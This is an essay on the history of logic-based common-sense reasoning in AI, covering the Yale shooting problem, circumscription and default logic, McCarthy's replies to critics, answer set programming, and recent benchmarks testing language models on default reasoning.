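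We can also start at the end and work backward. We assume that the shot is not abnormal for Fred's being alive. Then, by axiom 3, the gun can't be loaded in S2. But it was loaded in S1, so it mysteriously became unloaded during the wait. By axiom 4 this is abnormal, so we have *ab(loaded, wait, S1)*. Everything else can be normal, so in this model Fred is alive in S1, S2 and S3.

Each model has one abnormality among the events that take place, either *ab(alive, shoot, S2)* or *ab(loaded, wait, S1)*. (Both also make it abnormal to shoot Fred straight after loading, but that never happens, and the models agree about it.) Every model must have at least one of these two abnormalities, because axiom 3 forces the first if the gun is loaded in S2, and axiom 4 forces the second if it isn't. A smaller model would have to drop one without adding the other, which is impossible, so both models are minimal.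 Fred dies in only one of them, so we can't conclude that he dies, only that he is alive or dead.

This is more troubling than the Nixon case, where two different defaults conflict and an open answer seems right. The shooting problem has only one default, that events are normal, and people have no doubt about the outcome. The conflict arises because assuming that one event is normal lets us deduce that another isn't.

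### The verdict and McCarthy's reply

Hanks and McDermott then replaced circumscription with a Reiter default that lets us assume, for any fact, event and situation, that they are not abnormal. This produced two extensions, matching the two models. McDermott and Doyle's logic had the same problem, and so did versions using a different notation for time. Hanks and McDermott concluded that the logics were "inherently incapable of representing this kind of default reasoning". McDermott was rejecting a system he had helped to invent, and he soon turned against the logical approach more generally. The paper won a best-paper award at the 1986 AAAI conference, and a revised version, *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection*, appeared in 1987.

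McCarthy had already answered an earlier Yale report on the problem. In *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"* (January 1986), he agreed that the report raised important problems but was surprised by such general pessimism "on the small amount of evidence you have". He suggested that all three systems might handle the story with revised axioms, for instance by "reifying causes", or treating causes as objects that the axioms can refer to. He argued that to establish a definite negative result, one would have to find a general property of the required reasoning that logic-based systems lack. He added that this had happened once, when researchers discovered that the reasoning had to be nonmonotonic and every existing logic was monotonic.

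McCarthy also rejected the idea that circumscription needs a unique minimal model. Given suitable further defaults, the same circumscription that doesn't settle whether Nixon is a pacifist can still imply that he is conservative and that he affirms rather than swears an oath. McCarthy admitted that this did not answer the main problem.

He was right that one failed set of axioms doesn't show that every set will fail. But Hanks and McDermott had another objection that new axioms don't answer. Circumscription was supposed to be a simple, general addition that would minimize predicates in the right way. If researchers first decide which conclusions they want and then look for a minimization that yields them, the real theory is whatever guided that decision. Hanks and McDermott wrote that the formulas then become "hopefully harmless decorations to the actual theory".

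### Putting off abnormality

In the expected model, the abnormality comes later than in the other. Yoav Shoham therefore proposed preferring models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. Lifschitz (1986), in *Pointwise Circumscription*, changed circumscription to allow minimizing a predicate at one point at a time, so that earlier times could be given priority. Kautz, in *The Logic of Persistence*, generalized circumscription to similar effect. In all three approaches, the gun stays loaded during the wait and Fred dies.

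But people also reason from effects back to causes. Baker and Ginsberg, in *Temporal Projection and Explanation* (1989), tested the idea on a "murder mystery". Fred is alive at first, and we don't know whether the gun is loaded. Somebody shoots, then waits, and at the end Fred is dead. The natural conclusion is that the gun was loaded and the shot killed him. Preferring late abnormalities implies instead that he survived the shot and died during the wait. Preferring early abnormalities puts his death at the right moment, but we still can't conclude that the gun was loaded.

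### Stating the causes

Lifschitz (1987), in *Formal Theories of Action*, took a route closer to McCarthy's suggestion. He listed what each action causes:

- causes(load, loaded, true)
- causes(shoot, loaded, false)
- causes(shoot, alive, false)
- precond(loaded, shoot)

The last line makes a loaded gun a precondition of a successful shot. Two general axioms determine the value of a fact after an action. If an action succeeds and causes a fact to become true or false, the fact has that value afterwards. If an action doesn't affect a fact, the fact keeps its old value. We then minimize *causes* and *precond* instead of *ab*.

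The gun could become unloaded during the wait only if waiting caused it, which would require a fourth causal fact, *causes(wait, loaded, false)*. In the old version, the unexplained unloading avoided an abnormality when the gun was fired. Here, adding the fourth fact would not remove any of the other three, which are stated outright and hold whatever happens to Fred, so minimization excludes it. The gun stays loaded, the shot's one precondition is met, and Fred dies. Minimizing *precond* also addresses the qualification problem, since we assume that an action has no preconditions beyond those the axioms require.

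McCarthy presented these axioms in *Mathematical Logic in Artificial Intelligence* (1987) and agreed that they worked. But he expected them to need changes, and wondered whether a large body of common-sense knowledge written this way would bring "other unpleasant surprises".

Baker and Ginsberg described one. The original axioms don't connect *dead* with *alive*, so suppose we add that Fred is dead exactly when he is not alive. We would like to derive that shooting causes him to be dead as well as not alive, without writing another causal fact. But there is another minimal way to satisfy the axioms, in which *loading* the gun kills him. The difficulty of deriving an action's indirect effects is called the ramification problem. In 1989 Baker and Ginsberg considered none of the proposed corrections completely satisfactory, although the causal approach did solve their murder mystery.

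### Changing what may vary

Andrew Baker solved the problem by keeping *ab* and changing the circumscription policy. In the original Yale version, the situation reached by waiting, S2, is fixed, but the facts that hold in it may vary. Minimizing abnormality can therefore leave the gun unloaded in S2, which avoids an abnormality when somebody fires it.

Baker did the reverse. He held fixed what is true in each situation and let the *result* function vary, which left open which situation an action leads to. He also added axioms guaranteeing a situation for every combination of the relevant facts, so there is always one in which Fred is alive and the gun is loaded, whether or not anyone ever reaches it. Shooting in that situation is abnormal however the results are chosen. If waiting led to a situation with an unloaded gun, that would add an abnormality without removing another. So waiting leaves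 the gun loaded, and Fred dies.

In a later version, Baker and Ginsberg attached abnormality to a description of the state, such as "alive, loaded", instead of to the sequence of actions that led there. This also solved the murder mystery, because the abnormality of being shot with a loaded gun is present in any case, whereas death from an unloaded gun or from waiting would add another. The approach handled indirect effects such as *dead* too. However, the user had to supply complete descriptions of the possible states, which Baker and Ginsberg acknowledged was fairly restrictive.

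Baker's solution supports McCarthy's view that ordinary circumscription might be enough. It also supports the objection from Yale, because it depends on choosing what may vary in a way nobody had considered until the obvious choice failed.

### From defaults to answer sets

Hanks and McDermott had tested default logic by translating McCarthy's abnormality predicate into it. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, points out that they did not use the default Reiter himself had proposed for the frame problem. In simplified form, this is

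R₀(x) : R₁(x) / R₁(x).

Under the frame default, if x has property R before an action, and it is consistent to assume that x still has it afterwards, one concludes that it does. Few people noticed the difference, and by 1987 the frame default looked like a dead end. Nobody had tried it on a particular problem, and there was no software for doing so. Some researchers avoided defaults altogether by generating axioms such as "if somebody is in the room now and wasn't before, that person entered".

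The frame default alone would not have given Reiter a solution. If we write "shooting with a loaded gun kills Fred" as an ordinary implication, we can still assume that Fred stays alive, infer backward that the gun was not loaded, and so block the default that would have kept it loaded. The remedy came from logic programming. In 1987 Nicole Bidoit and Christine Froidevaux showed that rules in the programming language Prolog resemble Reiter's defaults. Like Planner, Prolog can treat a failed attempt to prove *p* as establishing "not *p*", which corresponds to the consistency test in a default. So partial implementations of default logic already existed when Reiter published it, though nobody realized this.

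Logic programmers write the effects of actions as one-way rules. Such a rule derives "Fred is not alive" from "the gun is loaded" and "somebody shoots", but it derives nothing about the gun from "Fred is alive". The rules therefore don't allow reasoning backward from Fred's survival to an unloaded gun, and since no rule unloads the gun during the wait, Fred dies in the only solution. McCarthy might not have liked this remedy, since in 1987 he called programs that use implications in only one direction specialized and expected the need for them to be temporary.

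Prolog could not do everything default logic required. Given the two rules "*p* if not *q*" and "*q* if not *p*", it loops until it runs out of memory. Michael Gelfond and Lifschitz defined the solutions of such programs, called answer sets, by adapting Reiter's extensions to simple rules. The program above has two answer sets, one containing *p* and the other *q*. Other researchers then built programs such as smodels, dlv and clingo to find answer sets. An answer set solver first replaces the variables in the rules with particular names. It then searches for solutions using techniques from satisfiability solvers, which look for ways to make a propositional formula true.

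Writing a problem as rules and having a solver find its answer sets is called answer set programming, and the frame default survives there as a single line:

in1(X) :- in0(X), not -in1(X).

X is in the room afterwards if X was there before and the program can't derive that X is no longer there. If the program states that Alice is in the room, that Bob isn't, and that Bob then enters, clingo returns an answer set with both of them in the room. These solvers can also use the causal approach to action, through translations such as the one Lifschitz and Yang give in *Translating First-Order Causal Theories into Answer Set Programming*.

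In 2001 a team including Gelfond published the RCS Advisor, a program for the thrusters that manoeuvred the Space Shuttle in orbit. It checked whether the crew could still carry out a manoeuvre after several parts had failed. Under one of its rules, a frame default, a wire keeps its value from one moment to the next unless the program can derive otherwise. Flipping a switch directly changes only the switch's position, and the program derived the effects on the rest of the system from general rules about the equipment. Lifschitz explains that the designers preferred the frame default to axioms listing every possible explanation of a change because such axioms are hard to generate when actions have indirect effects.

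## Objections to formalizing common sense in logic, and McCarthy's replies

After the shooting problem, McDermott attacked the whole programme of logicism, which was to write common-sense knowledge as logical sentences and have programs reason from them. His *A Critique of Pure Reason* appeared in the journal *Computational Intelligence* in 1987, with commentaries by other researchers. McCarthy wrote notes on a draft of the paper in October 1986 but did not publish them.

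### How much reasoning is deduction?

As McDermott described it, logicism starts from a premise that almost everyone in AI accepted, that programs need a lot of knowledge. Logicists add that we can write this knowledge down before we write the programs. But that is useful only if much of the inference from facts to conclusions is deduction, and McDermott thought very few interesting inferences are deductive. If you find an empty soda cup, you can guess what happened, but your guess doesn't follow from the facts.

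In *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), McCarthy granted that the soda-cup inference includes something besides deduction, but he thought deduction was an essential part of it. Similarly, he thought that people planning within a simplified model of a situation do something very like proving that the plan will work. They need other kinds of reasoning to choose the model and satisfy themselves that it fits the world. For example, you can find the height of a building by dropping a barometer off it and timing the fall. The formula *s = ½gt²* gives the height, but you need common sense to choose the formula and decide what to time.

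McDermott also rejected six defences of logicism. One was that deduction is a useful idealization of thought. McCarthy thought this defence was correct, but said researchers also needed to understand how people set up and maintain an idealization. Another was that a second set of axioms, a metatheory, could specify how the program should use the first. McDermott replied that there is nothing general to say about metatheories, and that writing one for a particular case is just programming. McCarthy agreed that this was no defence, since the first set has to be right anyway.

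Logicists could also point to the success of logic programming. McCarthy called this a good clue, but he didn't think logic programming could supply all the logic an intelligent program needs. In 1990 he gave an example in which a container is sterile if all the bacteria in it are dead, and heating a container kills any bacterium inside. Given these facts, a Prolog program establishes that a heated can is sterile by checking each bacterium on a list, whereas in first-order logic one can prove it for all bacteria at once.

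The sixth and last defence was nonmonotonic reasoning. McCarthy pointed out that its formal study was less than ten years old, and that his group had already produced two formalisms in which Fred dies. He expected McDermott to find new problems, perhaps one that would take years to solve. But he said that beating the logicists would take a much better method that "isn't just logic in disguise". He bet that anyone who devised a formalism for general common-sense knowledge, and expressed that knowledge "in a communicable form", would end up reintroducing most of logic.

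This was risky. McCarthy conceded in the same notes that nobody had managed to write down people's knowledge separately from how they use it, and that even formalizations of toy worlds had serious unsolved problems.

An unsigned draft in McCarthy's files, *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* (1986), gives a better answer to the complaint about deduction. It argues that what matters is which inferences a program can usefully make by deduction, not which ones people make that way. Someone who has never studied geometry may see from a picture that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles. Deductive geometry turns the same step into a proof, and AI systems would be much worse at handling shapes without it. The draft adds that each such advance took years of foundational work. That is a good reason for patience, but it doesn't show that everyday knowledge will eventually be formalized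 too.

The published commentaries disagreed too. Jon Doyle, who had invented a nonmonotonic logic with McDermott, largely sided with him. In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology* (1987), Doyle argued that reasoning is an activity. Most of what follows from a set of beliefs is useless, so a reasoner must choose which inferences to make based on its goals as well as its beliefs. Doyle therefore regarded a default as a preference for making a certain assumption. But he was more optimistic than McDermott about writing knowledge down before programming, provided that the knowledge includes preferences and plans.

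Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, discussed McDermott's example of deciding whether a paper clip could serve as a key chain. A program with a three-dimensional model of the wire and the key might make some of the necessary inferences easily. They thought logic was good for showing that a line of reasoning is sound, but not for finding one.

Nils Nilsson of Stanford defended logicism. Birnbaum's *Rigor mortis* (1991) quotes his response that procedures belonged to computer science in general and AI researchers had no special claim on them. Birnbaum objected that this would leave vision, attention and the control of movement outside AI. The objection seems fair, since redefining the field doesn't answer McDermott's question about how much deduction can do.

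### Probability

Other critics thought the logicists should use probability instead of logic. If most birds fly, a program could store the probability that a bird flies and calculate with it.

McCarthy had discussed this idea in 1980, in the *Missionaries and Cannibals* section of his paper on circumscription. He argued that giving a bridge a probability requires a sample space, the set of possibilities under consideration, and that people settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before they have one. He also doubted that a story about cannibals with these peculiar habits has a probability at all, which makes it hard to take seriously the probability of a bridge *given* the story. He concluded that even a program with information about probabilities needs a way to get from the stated facts to the normal situation.

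Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability* (1985) claimed that probability was all a program needed for reasoning under uncertainty. He thought most objections to it came from treating a probability as a frequency, which requires many repeated trials. He defined it instead as a measure of belief in a proposition, given particular evidence. If you know that a die is loaded but not which number it favours, you should give a six a probability of 1/6, as you would with a fair die. But with the loaded die, you expect to change that probability after seeing some throws.

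Cheeseman wanted to replace the default that birds fly unless proved otherwise with "Most birds fly", which a program would combine with any other evidence. Suppose the probability that something flies is 0.9 given that it is a bird, and 0 given that it is a penguin. If the program is told that Tweety is a bird, and then that Tweety is a penguin, the probability it assigns to Tweety flying drops from 0.9 to 0. The two probabilities don't contradict each other because they are based on different evidence.

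In 1990, McCarthy replied that the people who wanted to replace defaults with probabilistic rules had not worked out exactly which probabilistic sentences to use. He also expected probabilistic reasoning to turn out nonmonotonic once somebody had fully formalized it. For example, a program that accepts anything with a probability above 0.8 accepts that Tweety flies, then has to retract this when new information lowers the probability.

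Cheeseman doesn't really answer McCarthy's point about the sample space. He wrote that one can assign equal probabilities once the possibilities are defined, and that no theory is useful for an undefined problem. He left finding the possibilities to logic, but McCarthy wanted circumscription for that step.

However, probability can add up small risks, which circumscription can't do. If a plan depends on 50 independent conditions, each 99% likely to hold, the probability that they all hold is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. A program that circumscribes obstacles will assume that nothing goes wrong, without accounting for the roughly two-in-five chance that the plan fails.

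The dispute between logical and probabilistic approaches was still unsettled in 1990. *Uniform Accountability for Modes of Reasoning* (1988) noted that AI researchers had stopped ignoring probabilistic methods, but that the issues were not "cut-and-dried". McCarthy still thought nonmonotonic logic was likely to work better than a probabilistic theory of the common-sense world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* discusses hybrid "logics of extreme probabilities" alongside default logic and circumscription. In such a logic, "birds fly" means roughly that the probability that something flies, given that it is a bird, is as close to 1 as we like.

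### Ambiguity and contradiction

In 1972 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus said that computers couldn't have "ambiguity tolerance". McCarthy complained in 1990 that Dreyfus hadn't explained the concept much, but thought nonmonotonic reasoning made it possible to define some forms of it and build them into programs.

His example was the philosophers' distinction between *de re* and *de dicto*. Suppose a program is told that Ann wants to meet the mayor. This could mean that she wants to meet a particular person who happens to be the mayor (*de re*), or that she wants to meet whoever holds the office (*de dicto*). A program without this distinction can assume by default that both are true, which usually does no harm. If it is then told that Ann wants to see an old friend and that she doesn't know the friend is the mayor, the default leads to a contradiction. The program can then split its concept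 of wanting to meet someone into two.

So a program could start with a crude concept and refine it later. But finding the right way to split the concept seems harder, and McCarthy's short reply doesn't explain how a program would do that.

The contradiction is useful because the program can trace it to a default. Carl Hewitt, the inventor of Planner, thought that contradictions usually have deeper causes, and that McDermott had missed logic's fundamental problem. In *Metacritique of Mcdermott's Critique of Pure Reason*, Hewitt (1986) gave the example of two reasonable theories about the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, one implying that the plant will be safe on a certain day and the other that it won't. A program that contains both theories can prove any sentence *q*. From *safe* it can derive *safe ∨ q*, and from this and *¬safe* it can derive *q*. Circumscription doesn't help, because contradictory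 facts have no models and therefore no minimal models. Birnbaum made a similar criticism, that on the logicists' account of meaning a single inconsistency makes a whole knowledge base gibberish.

McCarthy's later work on contexts suggests a partial answer. He wrote *holds(p, c)* to mean that *p* is true in context *c*. A program can record that a person is at the office in a five o'clock context and not in a six o'clock context. These statements don't conflict, and together they imply that the person left in between. The program could likewise keep the two theories about the nuclear plant in separate contexts. But it would still have to decide which theory to rely on, and Hewitt thought this required debate and negotiation, because deduction works only within a single theory.

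The philosopher Joseph Agassi argued that ordinary thinking isn't nonmonotonic. In a 1988 review, which McCarthy (1988) quoted while preparing a reply, Agassi wrote that McCarthy's examples concern statements "taken in the context in which they are stated". On this view, the builder who puts a top on the birdcage makes an ordinary deduction using the unstated premise that the bird can fly. But the builder still has to decide which unstated premises to adopt, and may have to drop them later. McCarthy argued that every context involves unstated presuppositions. His rules for carrying a fact from one context to another therefore allow exceptions, which he marked with the abnormality predicate.

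### Absorbing new facts

McCarthy also wanted a standard for judging a formalization. In *Notes on Elaboration Tolerance and Reifying Contexts*, McCarthy (1988) made a first attempt at a systematic treatment of what he called elaboration tolerance. A formalization is elaboration tolerant to the extent that people can extend it to cover new facts and circumstances without starting again. Ideally, they just add sentences. Changing a number is also fairly easy, but adding an argument to a predicate is a bigger change because it affects the existing sentences that use the predicate.

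Amarel's three-digit representation of the missionaries and cannibals does badly by this standard. Suppose only one missionary and one cannibal can row. The state 331 records how many people are on the starting bank, but once people start crossing, three digits can't show which bank the rowers are on. Somebody has to redesign the representation and the rules for crossing. If the program instead has a default that people can row, one can add a sentence naming the exceptions. McCarthy eventually collected about twenty variants of the puzzle for testing formalizations.

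Elaboration tolerance is a much harder test than getting one example right. Lifschitz's causal axioms solved the shooting problem but failed once someone added a harmless definition of *dead*.

McCarthy applied a similar standard to his own work. In one puzzle, Mr. S knows the sum of two numbers and Mr. P knows their product, and the solver has to find the numbers from what each man says about what he and the other know. McCarthy expressed the puzzle in first-order logic and could derive an arithmetic condition that determines the numbers. But he said this wasn't good enough for AI. He wanted the solution to use the same general facts about knowledge that a robot would use to reason about what a travel agent knows.

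### Systems that learn common sense

Large language models have a lot of common sense that nobody wrote down as axioms. They learn it mostly from text, and researchers have begun to test them on the kinds of examples McCarthy and Reiter used.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave 28 models 20 instances of each of 20 patterns of default reasoning, including versions of Tweety, the penguins and the Nixon case. A typical question was whether one can "defeasibly infer" that Mary isn't an adult from "Adults have driving licenses" and the fact that Mary doesn't have one. Several leading models did well, but asking models to reason step by step often made them worse. Among models that scored above 75% without such a prompt, accuracy fell by an average of 11.14%.

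Most of the models also had trouble distinguishing default conclusions from deductive ones, or they treated "birds fly" as "all birds fly". McCarthy's method depends on these distinctions. The study measured the models against expert judgements, though, and people don't always agree with the experts. When people know that someone is an exception to one default, they often hesitate to apply an unrelated default to that person.

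In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) tested whether models take conclusions back. They used invented words such as "Kitylu" so that a model couldn't rely on knowledge of real penguins. Each conversation begins with some rules and a hypothesis, then adds one fact at a time. After each fact, the model has to answer yes, no or unknown to whether the hypothesis holds. In some conversations it also has to say whether the fact strengthened or weakened the hypothesis.

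The researchers tested nine models on 900 conversations with 18,390 questions. GPT-5.1 averaged 72.5%, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B averaged 46.2%. GPT-5.1 correctly decided whether a hypothesis followed from default rules 64.3% of the time on the easy set and 55.1% on the hard one.

Nearly all the models handled facts that supported their current answer better than facts that defeated it. Several correctly identified a new fact as weakening the hypothesis but then didn't change their answer. This failure matters because McCarthy needed a way to withdraw conclusions, which ordinary logic couldn't provide. But GPT-5.1 was no longer among the strongest models when the study appeared, so the scores are weak evidence of the limits of learned systems.

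McCarthy challenged his critics to find a method that was much better than logic and not logic in disguise. Language models have met this challenge in the breadth of everyday questions they can answer. No set of hand-written axioms covers nearly as wide a range, and the models don't work by applying axioms that somebody gave them.

Language models only partly meet McCarthy's other requirement, that the knowledge be in a communicable form. You can tell a language model in ordinary English that the bird is a penguin, and it can use that fact in its next answer. This is close to what McCarthy wanted from the advice taker. But the model stores what it learned in training as a huge collection of numbers. People can't simply read off what it knows about birds, correct one sentence and give the result to another program. To change that knowledge permanently, they usually have to adjust the numbers.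 McCarthy complained in 1990 about "education by brain surgery", his name for the similar practice of modifying programs or their databases directly.

Researchers have also returned to logic to check the models. Sadhu and colleagues used a formal theory of inheritance with exceptions to compute the correct answer at each turn. *ArgGYM* (2026), another benchmark with automatically checked answers, argues that defeasible reasoning needs the exact verification that already helps train models in mathematics and code. Other researchers have a language model translate McCarthy's variants of the missionaries puzzle into formal rules, then correct a few mistakes by hand and use a solver to find the crossings. McCarthy predicted that his rivals would have to reintroduce most of logic. So far they have needed it to check answers and solve some kinds of problems, but not to give the models common sense.
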